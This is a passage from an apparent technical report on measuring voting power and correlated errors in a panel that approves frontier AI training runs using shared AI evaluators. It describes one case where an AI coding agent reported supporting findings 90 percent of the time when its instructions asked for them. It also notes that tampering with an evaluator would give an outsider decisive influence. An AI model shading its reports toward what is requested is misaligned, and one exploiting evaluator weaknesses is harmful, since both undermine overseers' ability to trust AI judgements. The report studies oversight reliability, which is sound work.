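| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

Once λ passes one half, where ρ is only 0.25, the evaluator is more likely to decide the outcome than any auditor is to cast a critical vote. This is already the case at a correlation of 0.4. A3 loses power in proportion to ρ, while A1 and A2 lose the influence of their own judgement in proportion to λ, which is larger. Until reliance is total, the independent auditor's own judgement has more influence than that of either auditor who shares the evaluator.

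At ρ = 0.64, A3 is critical with probability 0.045. That is a better guide to whether its vote makes a difference than its roll-call figure of 0.071, which includes refusals that A1 and A2 would have caused anyway.

If the two auditors rely on the evaluator to different degrees, ρ is the product of their probabilities of following its report. An auditor who always follows the report and one who follows it 40 percent of the time also have a correlation of 0.4. A3 therefore benefits if either auditor follows the report less often.

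Treating yes and no votes as equally likely is a simplification. If D always votes yes, A3's probabilities of being critical double, because only G's approval is uncertain. If a yes vote has probability 0.9 for each of A1, A2 and the evaluator, A1 and A2 disagree with probability 0.18 × (1 − ρ) instead of 0.50 × (1 − ρ). A3 would then be critical less often even without a shared evaluator, but sharing one would still reduce A3's probability of being critical by the same proportion.

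Boland and colleagues' model has mostly been used for a different purpose, finding out when a majority is likely to be right. Karge and colleagues calculate how much influence a leader can have before a large group will repeat the leader's mistakes. If members choosing between two options would be right 70 percent of the time on their own, the limit is reached when each follows the leader with a probability of about 0.29. The correlation between any two members' votes would then be only 0.08. The exact limit does not carry over to a group as small as three auditors, but it shows that a low correlation does not prove that relying on a shared evaluator is harmless.

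### Kaniovski's general method

In the λ model, the correlation comes from a single shared source. An analyst may instead have only estimates of how often each member votes yes and how strongly each pair of members is correlated. With Kaniovski's method, the analyst uses those estimates to look for a probability for every possible set of yes votes.

For two voters, the pairwise figures are enough to determine the probability of each voting pattern. There are four patterns and four equations, because the probabilities must add up to 1, match each of the two voters' yes-probabilities, and match the chance that both say yes. Three voters have eight patterns but only seven equations. The whole panel has 32 patterns and 16 equations, so many different distributions can fit the same pairwise figures.

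Voting power can differ greatly even when the correlation between each pair of auditors stays the same. Suppose each of three auditors says yes half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0. If they vote independently, at least two of them say yes half the time. But they might also vote so that the number of yes votes is always odd, with the four possible patterns equally likely. Each pair is still uncorrelated, although anyone who knew two of the votes could work out the third. At least two auditors now say yes only when all three do, which happens a quarter of the time. If the number of yes votes were always even, again with the four possible patterns equally likely, at least two would say yes three quarters of the time.

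D is critical when G and at least two auditors vote yes. If G votes yes half the time, independently of the auditors, D's probability of being critical is 0.125 in the odd case, 0.25 under independence and 0.375 in the even case, although the pairwise correlations are 0 in all three. Real auditors are unlikely to vote as they do in the odd and even cases, but the example shows a limit of pairwise correlations. When each auditor votes yes half the time, these correlations determine how often all three agree, here a quarter of the time, but not how often they agree on yes rather than no.

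Kaniovski chooses the possible distribution closest to independence, meaning the one whose probabilities have the smallest sum of squared differences from those of independent votes. If any distribution fits the figures, exactly one is closest. Some figures fit no distribution, such as those that would require three auditors to all disagree with each other on a yes-or-no question.

If the panel's only correlated pair is A1 and A2, with correlation ρ, the method gives A3 a probability of (1 − ρ)/8 of being critical. This matches the λ model because A3's probability depends on only one correlated pair.

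Kaniovski's main example is a committee of four that needs three votes to pass a proposal. One member votes independently, and the other three members' votes are correlated. The independent member is critical when exactly two of the others vote yes. If all the votes were independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the probability of this would be 0.375. A correlation of 0.2 between each pair of the others reduces it to 0.300, because the three are more often unanimous. A correlation of −0.2 raises it to 0.450.

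The loss grows with the number of correlated members. In a committee of five with simple majority voting, a correlation of 0.2 among the other four cuts the independent member's probability by 40 percent, from 0.375 to 0.225. The λ model gives a similar result, 0.240, but at a correlation of 0.5 it gives 0.094 while Kaniovski's formula gives 0. An analyst who knows that the members share an evaluator should therefore model the evaluator directly, and use Kaniovski's method only when the source of the correlation is unknown. In the lecture *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*, Kaniovski also suggests calculating the lowest and highest power consistent with the figures, which is more honest when little is known.

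Kaniovski also finds that uneven probabilities of voting yes can distort the Banzhaf measure more than correlation does, which is another reason to start by estimating how often D says yes.

### How far the two indices miss

Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, tested the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices on every possible voting rule with up to six members. Bahadur's formula starts with the probability each voting pattern would have if votes were independent, then corrects it for correlations among pairs and larger groups. When votes were positively correlated, both indices tended to overstate a member's probability of being critical. The Shapley-Shubik index was closer to the true probability in most cases, including the Council of the European Union. Kaniovski and Das conclude that the Banzhaf index may be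 ideal for designing a constitution, but that the Shapley-Shubik index is better for analysing a body once its constitution is in place.

An average over every possible rule may not hold for a particular panel, so the next table applies the λ model to the five-member panel. It sets ρ = 0.4 between every pair of members who share the evaluator. The other members vote independently, and all votes are even.

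| Who shares the evaluator | D | G | A1 and A2, each | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| All three auditors | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| G and all three auditors | 0.380 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| All five members | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Banzhaf measure | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

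If all five members share an evaluator, the Shapley-Shubik index is closer for each of them. This agrees with *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013), which finds that the index is sometimes a good approximation when everyone's votes have a moderate positive correlation.

If only A1 and A2 share an evaluator, the Banzhaf measure is exact for every member except A3. The Shapley-Shubik index is wrong for all five members. It is closer than the Banzhaf measure for A3, but still overstates A3's chance of casting the deciding vote by a third.

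Correlation can also increase a reviewer's power, as it does for D. When G and the auditors share an evaluator, they approve together more often, and those are the cases in which D's veto makes a difference. D's probability of being critical rises from 0.25 to 0.38, which is higher than its value on either index. As reliance on the evaluator becomes total, D's probability approaches 0.5, while each auditor's falls to 0.

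Kaniovski's lecture describes an extreme case of what happens to the auditors, in which three people who always agree decide by majority vote. Changing any one vote would still leave a majority of two, so none of them is ever critical. Kaniovski says such voters "may have power, but they have no voting power". If three auditors always follow the same evaluator, every run still needs their approval, but no single auditor's vote can change the result.

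## Telling influence from agreement

Every member of a group can have zero probability of being critical even though the group makes its own decisions. In an example discussed at the 2007 Voting Power and Procedures workshop in Warwick, five people decide by simple majority and never split 3 to 2. The other 12 divisions, two unanimous and ten with a single dissenter, are equally likely. Changing one vote never changes the outcome, so nobody is ever critical. Yet the five approve half of all proposals, and no outsider has a vote. In *Discussion topic*, a note written for the workshop, Machover (2007) calls it "absurd to claim that the voters here are powerless".

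Any two voters in this example agree in 8 of the 12 divisions, so the correlation ρ between their votes is only 1/3. Voters who share a leaning in Straffin's model have the same correlation, but under majority rule each of five such voters is critical a fifth of the time. The workshop votes are also exchangeable, so in a roll call each voter is still pivotal with probability 1/5. That figure is the same for any exchangeable votes among five voters, so it can't show whether one of them is leading the others.

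For a member who votes independently, the probability of being critical does measure influence. Machover explains that if the member becomes slightly more likely to vote yes, the probability of approval rises by that increase multiplied by the probability of being critical. When the votes of A1 and A2 have a correlation of 0.64, A3 is critical with probability 0.045. If A3 became 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the panel's approval rate would rise by about 0.45 percentage points. The analyst can't do the same calculation for A1 without knowing whether A2's votes would change too.

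### Being on the winning side

Penrose started from success, the probability that a member gets the result it voted for, which equals 1/2 plus half the Banzhaf measure when everyone tosses coins. But when votes depend on each other, a powerless member can have a high success score. Machover imagines a dictator, whose vote alone decides, and a null player who always happens to agree with the dictator. Both always get the result they vote for, but only the dictator influences it. The same could happen on the training panel if an adviser had a recorded vote that didn't count and always voted as G did. If the panel's five members tossed coins, the adviser and G would each succeed with probability 5/8. An auditor, who can sometimes block a run, would succeed with probability 9/16.

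In *Success versus decisiveness*, Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2004) prove that the link between success and being critical holds for every voting rule only if all divisions are equally likely. A voter's probability of success always equals the probability of being critical plus "luck", the probability of getting one's way without being critical. In the workshop example, each voter succeeds with probability 5/6 but is never critical, so all of that success is luck.

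They still defend success as a standard for judging rules, because voters may care more about getting the right result than about having caused it. They also recommend measuring a member's success separately for yes and no votes. For a safety panel, the most useful of these figures is probably how often a run goes ahead despite a reviewer's objection.

Suppose A1 and A2 have correlation ρ, the other members vote independently, and everyone votes yes half the time. If A1 objects, the run goes ahead only if all four others approve. D and G both approve with probability 1/4, A2 disagrees with A1 with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and A3 approves half the time. If A3 objects, A1 and A2 must both approve, which has probability (1 + ρ)/4. The probabilities of being overruled are therefore:

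A1 or A2: (1 − ρ)/16

A3: (1 + ρ)/16

With no correlation, the panel overrules a given auditor's objection about 6 percent of the time. At ρ = 0.64, it overrules A1's or A2's objections about 2 percent of the time and A3's about 10 percent.

### Separating yes from no

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, base their measures on both the voting rule and the probability of each division. They calculate separately how often a member is critical when it votes yes and when it votes no. The two figures can differ greatly if votes are correlated. If G and all three auditors always follow the same evaluator, and D votes independently, G is critical 1/4 of the time overall, but only when it votes yes. It is critical in half of those cases, because it could stop a run that D and the auditors support. When G votes no, the auditors vote no as well,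 so G could not get the run approved by switching to yes.

The separation doesn't solve the workshop problem, because the five voters are never critical on either kind of vote. Conditional success doesn't distinguish the dictator from the null player either, since the outcome always matches each one's vote, whether that vote is yes or no.

### Finding allies

Machover suggested that the usual concept of power may be too individualistic for votes that depend on each other. Beisbart develops this suggestion in *Groups Can Make a Difference* (2008), which credits the workshop example to G. Wilmers. Beisbart asks how large a group a member would need to join before the group could reverse the decision by changing its votes. A member has rank 1 in a division if it could reverse the decision alone, rank 2 if it needs one partner, and so on. Each member has a list of powers, which are its probabilities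 of having each rank.

In the workshop example, suppose only voter 1 votes yes. Voters 2 and 3 could reverse the result by both changing their votes, so voter 2 has rank 2. Voter 1 already votes yes and needs two others to change, so voter 1 has rank 3. After a unanimous vote, every voter has rank 3. Over the 12 divisions, each voter has rank 1 with probability 0, rank 2 with probability 2/3 and rank 3 with probability 1/3.

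If all three auditors follow the same mistaken report and D and G approve the run, one auditor who notices the mistake cannot change the result, but two can.

The higher ranks are less useful for comparing members, because even a null player has power of rank 2 when another member could have reversed the decision alone. If the panel's five members toss coins, the adviser whose vote doesn't count has rank 2 with probability 15/32, almost the same as an auditor's 1/2. To distinguish them, Beisbart adds up the probabilities of each rank, starting from rank 1. One member has more power overall if its running total is never lower than the other's and is higher at least once. The auditor has more power by this test, since it has rank 1 in an eighth of the divisions and the adviser never does.

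Beisbart deliberately ignores how easily a group could form. Two auditors who never speak count as possible partners, as do two members who have always voted against each other. Beisbart argues that people can have a power they never use. This seems right for a legal veto that a government has never used. But if the auditors all depend on the same evaluator for their information, there may be little real chance that two of them will notice its mistake.

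### The prediction value

*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) instead measures how much an observer learns about the outcome from one member's vote. The prediction value is the probability of approval given that the member votes yes, minus the probability of approval given that it votes no. In the workshop example, these probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6, so each voter has a prediction value of 2/3.

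For A1, the probability of approval after a no is the (1 − ρ)/16 found above. After a yes, the run also needs D, G and at least one of the other auditors. Both of the others refuse with probability (1 − ρ)/4, so the run goes ahead with probability 1/4 × [1 − (1 − ρ)/4] = (3 + ρ)/16. The same reasoning gives (3 − ρ)/16 after a yes from A3. The prediction values are therefore:

A1 or A2: (3 + ρ)/16 − (1 − ρ)/16 = (1 + ρ)/8

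A3: (3 − ρ)/16 − (1 + ρ)/16 = (1 − ρ)/8

When ρ is 0, every auditor's prediction value is 1/8, the same as its Banzhaf measure. As ρ rises to 1, the values for A1 and A2 rise to 1/4 and the value for A3 falls to 0. A3's prediction value always equals its probability of being critical, because A3 votes independently. A1 and A2 remain critical with probability 1/8 at every ρ, so their prediction values rise only because each one's vote better predicts the other's.

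Prediction value can also be calculated for an evaluator that has no vote. If A1 and A2 each follow its report with probability λ, as in the earlier model of partial reliance, the panel approves with probability (1 + λ)/8 after a favourable report and (1 − λ)/8 after an unfavourable one. The evaluator's prediction value is the difference, λ/4. At λ = 0.8, where ρ is 0.64, it is 0.20, more than four times A3's 0.045.

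An analyst could calculate the training panel members' prediction values correctly from voting records alone, even if nobody had disclosed which evaluator the members used. This follows from a consistency property that Koster and colleagues prove and illustrate with an overlooked lobbyist. If the probabilities of the recorded votes are right, adding the lobbyist to the model doesn't change anyone else's prediction value.

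Koster and colleagues also calculated prediction values for the 11 parties in the Dutch parliament, using 2,720 votes from 2008 to 2010. The party Verdonk had one seat and the Socialist Party had 25, but they voted the same way every time, so both scored 0.217. Their Banzhaf measures were 0.013 and 0.306, respectively. GreenLeft, an opposition party with seven seats, had the second-highest prediction value, 0.468, while Labour, a governing party with 33 seats, scored only 0.330. These values are plausible for forecasting votes, but it would be strange to conclude that GreenLeft had more influence than Labour.

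Koster and colleagues accept that the prediction value doesn't distinguish correlation from causation. A member without voting weight who always agrees with everyone else scores 1, whether the others follow that member, the member follows them, or they all follow someone else. Koster and colleagues see this as more of a strength than a flaw, because knowing that member's vote reveals the outcome in every case. That is a good defence of a forecasting measure, but a panel designer still can't use a high score as evidence that a reviewer leads the others.

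### Changing a vote from outside

An analyst who wants to separate leaders from followers has to ask what would happen if someone changed a member's vote without changing anything that led to it. In *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) describe three people who decide by majority. B always copies A, C votes independently, and all three vote no. If A had voted yes, B would have followed and the proposal would have passed. If B had voted yes, A and C would still have voted no and the proposal would have failed. A could therefore have changed the result, although neither A nor B is critical.

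One causal measure of a member's influence is the probability that the outcome would be different if the member's vote were different, with followers free to change their votes in response. *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008) proposes a related measure and compares voting to a medical treatment. Patients who choose a treatment may survive more often because they were healthier to begin with, so comparing them with other patients doesn't show how well the treatment works. The prediction value makes a similar comparison between proposals that a member supported and proposals that it opposed. A causal measure instead estimates what would have happened to the same proposals if the member had voted differently.

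One example is a court of three judges: a leader, a follower who votes the same way as the leader 90 percent of the time, and a third who votes independently. The leader's influence score is 0.9, the follower's is 0.5 and the independent judge's is 0.1. If the first two judges instead agree just as often because they share political views, each scores 0.5, since changing one's vote would not affect the other's.

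When D and G have both approved, which happens a quarter of the time, the training panel's auditors decide by majority, as in the court. Their scores are therefore the court's scores divided by four. A1 and A2 have a correlation of 0.8 throughout the table, and only the reason for it varies.

| Measure | A1 | A2 | A3 | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside change, if A2 follows A1 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.025 | none used |
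| Outside change, if both follow an evaluator | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Prediction value | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Probability of being critical | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0 |

The prediction value correctly measures a leader's influence but is just as high for a follower. The probability of being critical is correct for the follower but leaves out the leader's influence over others. If both auditors follow an evaluator, the probability of being critical is correct for the auditors but zero for the evaluator.

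The evaluator's prediction value equals its influence here only because, in the model, its report is independent of everything except the votes that follow it. Suppose instead that nobody reads the report, and that the three auditors and the evaluator always agree because every safety case is either obviously good or obviously bad. The evaluator would have a prediction value of 1/4, but changing its finding would never change a decision.

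The workshop example has no single answer under this test either, because we can't tell from the voting probabilities who influences whom. Bovens and Beisbart suppose that the five vote in a chain, each influenced by all those before. The five then score 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0, from first to last, although they all have the same prediction value. The fourth score depends on how the analyst treats divisions that never occur, and could be anything from 0 to 1/3. If the five agree only because they share the same views, each scores 0. This is less absurd than it first appeared, since no single vote would make a difference and the influence would lie with whatever forms their shared views.

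The test's main drawback is that it requires knowledge of causes. The same voting records could result from A1 leading A2, A2 leading A1, or both following an evaluator. Bovens and Beisbart suggest looking at who votes first, or changing the supposed leader's vote in an experiment to see whether others follow. Beisbart's list of ranks doesn't require this causal information, which Beisbart counts as an advantage because the information is often very hard to obtain.

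### Choosing a measure for the panel

Suppose all three auditors always follow one evaluator, and D, G and the evaluator's finding are independent and equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Changing the finding would change all three auditors' votes, which would change the decision whenever D and G both approved. This has probability 1/4. Changing the government's vote, G, would change the decision whenever D and the finding were both favourable, which also has probability 1/4. The evaluator therefore has as much influence on the decision as the government, even though it has no vote.

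The next table gives the scores in this case for each question a panel designer might ask, treating the evaluator's finding as a recorded vote that doesn't count.

| Question | Measure | Each auditor | Evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does this party get the result it favours? | Success | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| How often would changing its vote alone change the decision? | Probability of being critical | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
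| How often could it reverse the decision, alone or with one partner? | Beisbart's ranks 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| How much does its answer help to predict the decision? | Prediction value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| How often would changing its answer from outside change the decision? | Outside-change test | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A company planning its computing budget might reasonably use the prediction value, because it wants to know whether a run will be approved and may not care why. A designer deciding how well to protect the evaluator from tampering should use the outside-change test. In this case, anyone who could secretly alter its findings would have the government's influence over training runs without a seat on the panel.

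With more realistic voting probabilities, the evaluator could have more influence than the government. Suppose D always votes yes, the government approves 90 runs in 100, and the evaluator independently approves 70 in 100. Changing the evaluator's finding would change the decision for the 90 runs the government approves, while changing the government's vote would change it for only the 70 the evaluator approves. The evaluator's finding determines the decision more often when the government approves more runs.

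## Estimating how far reviewers' votes move together

The evaluator's influence in these examples depends on how closely the auditors follow it, and so far ρ has been an assumption. Setting it to zero would not be safe, because real votes are not independent, as Kaniovski (2013) shows with US Supreme Court votes in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*. Nobody appears to have measured ρ for people who review safety cases, so a panel would have to estimate its own. Until it does, the closest evidence comes from AI systems that judge text and from people who read AI findings in other kinds of work.

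### Recording what each reviewer used

The easiest step is for each reviewer to record, for every decision, which evaluator it consulted, which data and tests that evaluator used, and whether the reviewer saw the findings before forming its own view.

Product names don't reliably show whether two auditors used the same model. Perla, Mohanraj and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe AI judges that check video advertisements for product errors. Some of the model names they list are aliases that the provider updates, so anyone repeating their test might reach a newer model. Two auditors could therefore report the same evaluator name but have used different models. They could also hire different testing firms that both rely on the same model.

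An evaluator's instructions can also change its verdict. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI agents analyse the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With neutral instructions, one of the agents concluded in 10 percent of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the instructions asked for supporting findings, it did so in 90 percent of runs, although its statistical estimates hardly changed. An auditor who read only the verdict could not tell that the instructions had influenced it.

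An analyst can use these records to decide which pairs of reviewers to examine. The records don't give a value for ρ, because two auditors may receive the same report and only one may believe it.

### Judging the same cases with and without the findings

Measuring ρ requires the reviewers to judge the same set of cases both with and without the evaluator's findings. A panel can use past safety cases, or mock ones in which specialists have planted flaws, since it can hardly withhold relevant findings about a real training run.

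*iSight* (2026) describes a simple design from medicine. Pathologists judged images of stained tissue on their own, then saw an AI system's answers and could revise theirs. Each person's second answer can then be compared with their first. The weakness is that people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given, so auditors who read the evaluator's report first might follow it more closely than this design suggests.

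Random assignment avoids that problem. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without an AI assistant. Three auditors are too few for this, but each auditing firm could form two teams from its staff, with one team seeing the findings for odd-numbered cases and the other for even-numbered cases. The firm would then judge every case both with and without the findings, and nobody would judge the same case twice.

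The cases have to stay secret, above all from the evaluator's developer, because an evaluator that has seen the answers would look more reliable in the test than it is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested AI models on old forecasting questions and flagged 27 percent of them as questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

### Calculating ρ and its margin of error

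Let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of cases to which two auditors say yes, and b the share to which both say yes. Then:

ρ = (b − y₁y₂) ÷ √[y₁(1 − y₁) × y₂(1 − y₂)]

The numerator is how often both reviewers approve minus how often both would approve if their votes were independent. If each approves half the cases and both approve 35 in 100, ρ is (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. The analyst repeats the calculation for every pair, once with the findings and once without.

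An estimate needs a standard error, which is roughly the estimate's typical distance from the true value. For auditors who say yes half the time, it is about √[(1 − ρ²) ÷ n], where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of cases. With 20 cases and a correlation near 0.4, the standard error is about 0.2, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8. If A1 and A2 are the correlated pair, A3 is critical with probability 0.125 when the correlation is 0 and 0.025 when it is 0.8. With only 20 cases, the analyst therefore cannot tell whether A3 has all its usual power or a fifth of it.

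If five companies each attempt one or two frontier runs a year, the panel will need two to four years to vote on even 20 real runs, and the evaluator will probably change several times in that period.

Real votes may also be lopsided. Suppose each auditor approves 90 runs in 100 and ρ is again 0.4. The standard error for 20 cases rises to about 0.33. The two auditors also have a 39 percent chance of never refusing the same run, which could easily lead an analyst to conclude that they were independent. The designers of a mock set can reduce this imbalance by making half the cases deserve refusal.

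With 200 cases and evenly split votes, the standard error falls to 0.065. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that estimates for a panel of AI judges settled at about 200 items. Kohli also estimates uncertainty without a formula, by drawing a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

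Auditors are unlikely to read 200 full safety cases for a test. They could instead give separate verdicts on parts of a case, such as whether the security plan would stop an employee from stealing the weights. But ten verdicts on each of 20 cases provide less information than 200 independent ones, because a confusing case may mislead both auditors on several parts. Perla and colleagues had the same difficulty with scenes from a single advertisement, so they resampled whole advertisements to calculate their confidence intervals. An analyst should likewise resample whole safety cases.

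The most useful result is the difference between ρ with the findings and ρ without them, and it is harder to estimate than either value alone. If the two values are 0.5 and 0.1, and each is estimated from 100 cases, the difference of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.13. With 20 cases each, the standard error is about 0.3, and the analyst could not rule out that the evaluator had no effect.

### Clear cases and shared mistakes

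Suppose half the mock cases are sound and half are flawed. Two auditors who share no sources each judge 90 percent of each kind correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82 cases in 100, with both right on 81 and both wrong on 1. Each says yes half the time, so the correlation between their votes is 0.64, the same as for the two earlier auditors who each followed a report with probability 0.8.

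Both pairs have the same ρ, even though one is doing its job and the other mostly isn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address the same problem in AI models, where two accurate models agree often because both are right. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance.

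When the reviewers are auditors, the analyst can mark each verdict right or wrong and apply the formula for ρ to the mistakes instead of the votes. The two careful auditors then have a correlation of 0. A high correlation is a defect only when it is between mistakes, because the second auditor then catches few of the first one's mistakes.

The most dangerous mistake is to approve a flawed case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers make it together. If the reviewers pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the flawed cases, and r is the correlation between their mistakes on those cases, then:

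share of flawed cases that both pass = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two auditors each pass 10 percent of flawed cases, they both pass 1 percent of those cases when the correlation r between their votes on them is 0, 4.6 percent when r is 0.4, and 10 percent when r is 1. On the five-member panel, D and G need only two auditors' votes.

The evaluator may not be the cause of a high r, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes an audit of this kind for doctors and the AI systems they use, gives the example of breast scans, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. The auditors therefore also have to judge cases without the evaluator's findings. If r is just as high without them, the evaluator is not the cause.

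All of this requires knowing which cases are flawed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* would confine its audit to hospitals that can check each case against a reference standard. Such a standard is hard to replace because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, the scores and disagreements of a group of AI judges cannot reveal an error they all share unless the analyst has outside information or makes further assumptions. Planted flaws provide that information, but only about dangers somebody has already thought of. If the whole field overlooks a danger, the people who write the mock cases will probably overlook it too.

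Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They pair each claim with its opposite, so exactly one is true. Anyone who accepts both has made a mistake, and an analyst can detect it without knowing which claim is false. In their illustration, two reviewers both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the analyst can count 6 shared mistakes. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so the analyst sees only that they agree. The count is therefore a minimum for the number of shared mistakes. The method suits AI evaluators better than human auditors, who would soon notice that they were answering every question twice.

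### How alike AI evaluators are

When auditors use different evaluators, the correlation between their mistakes also depends on how alike those evaluators are.

Kohli tested nine AI models from seven families, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 1,000 pairs of short sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. Across the 36 pairs of models, the correlation between their mistakes ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. Kohli concludes that the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes.

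That figure comes from a formula for what statisticians call the effective sample size. With k judges and an average correlation r̄ between their mistakes:

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r̄]

Averaging the judgements of k independent judges divides the variance of the error by k. If the judges' errors are correlated, the variance falls by less. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would reduce the variance by the same amount. For Kohli's panel, it is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95 percent interval from 2.07 to 2.31.

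| Average correlation between mistakes | Three judges are worth | Nine judges are worth | The most that any number is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to biases. Twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. But their random errors still average out, so the group's verdicts become steadier without becoming much less biased, and reviewers could easily mistake that steadiness for accuracy.

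An analyst should not use the effective number as the number of voters in a voting rule. Suppose A1 and A2 always make the same mistakes, and A3 makes its own independently. The average correlation over the three pairs is 1/3, which gives an effective number of 1.8. But if A1 and A2 also always vote alike, A3's vote can never change the outcome. The formula works best when all pairs are about equally correlated, as they roughly were for Kohli's models but would not be for this panel.

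Kohli also found that a majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 percent of the items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent votes, the majority was right on about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Difficult items explain little of this, because the average correlation fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's mistakes among items of similar difficulty.

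Some of the answers counted as mistakes may not be mistakes, though, because people often disagreed about these sentences and a model that sided with a reasonable minority was marked wrong. Kohli estimates that human panels would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the model panels, but this is weak evidence that people are more independent. The estimate comes from simulated panels of ten, drawn from the pooled answers, so it leaves out any habits that real people share.

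*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar effective number, about 2.6, for a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shops. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number is low.

Spiro found an even higher correlation. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, and excluding the questions whose answers had probably leaked made almost no difference. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

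But 0.77 is not comparable with Kohli's 0.39. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have an error correlation of 1, even if they had never met, because the same events would surprise both. Some of the 0.77 must therefore reflect how uncertain the future was, not faults that the models share. Spiro quotes 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, which is a fair comparison only if the earlier researchers measured errors the same way.

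*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues independently found the same trend with their own measure. If the trend has continued, the best evaluators available to auditors in late 2026 may be more alike than the older models in these tests. Neither result can be used directly in a formula for yes-or-no votes, because those votes have only one possible wrong answer.

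Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. If a developer writes its safety case with one model and sends it to an evaluator built on a similar one, the evaluator could be too generous even though nobody has interfered with it.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families prevents shared mistakes. They gave true and false claims to 15 models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as its answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9 percent, against 9.8 percent for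 same-family pairs), and with another method it was slightly higher (8.9 percent, against 8.4 percent). How often each model was wrong mattered at least as much as how similar the models were, so an analyst should report the auditors' error rates next to r.

They also trained a detector to find shared mistakes among claims that two models both accepted. Given one shared mistake and one correct agreement, the best version ranked the mistake as more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of claims. On new kinds, which would include claims about a frontier model that does not yet exist, it did so only 64 to 66 percent of the time.

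A scientific paper is closer to a safety case than sentence pairs, exam questions or short factual claims are, because a reviewer has to follow a long technical argument and find its weak points. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test, much like a mock safety case, in which each paper contained 9 or 12 planted errors. The correlations between different AI reviewers' error detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For errors in numbers and citations, two of the systems hardly agreed beyond chance, so differently built evaluators can miss different things.

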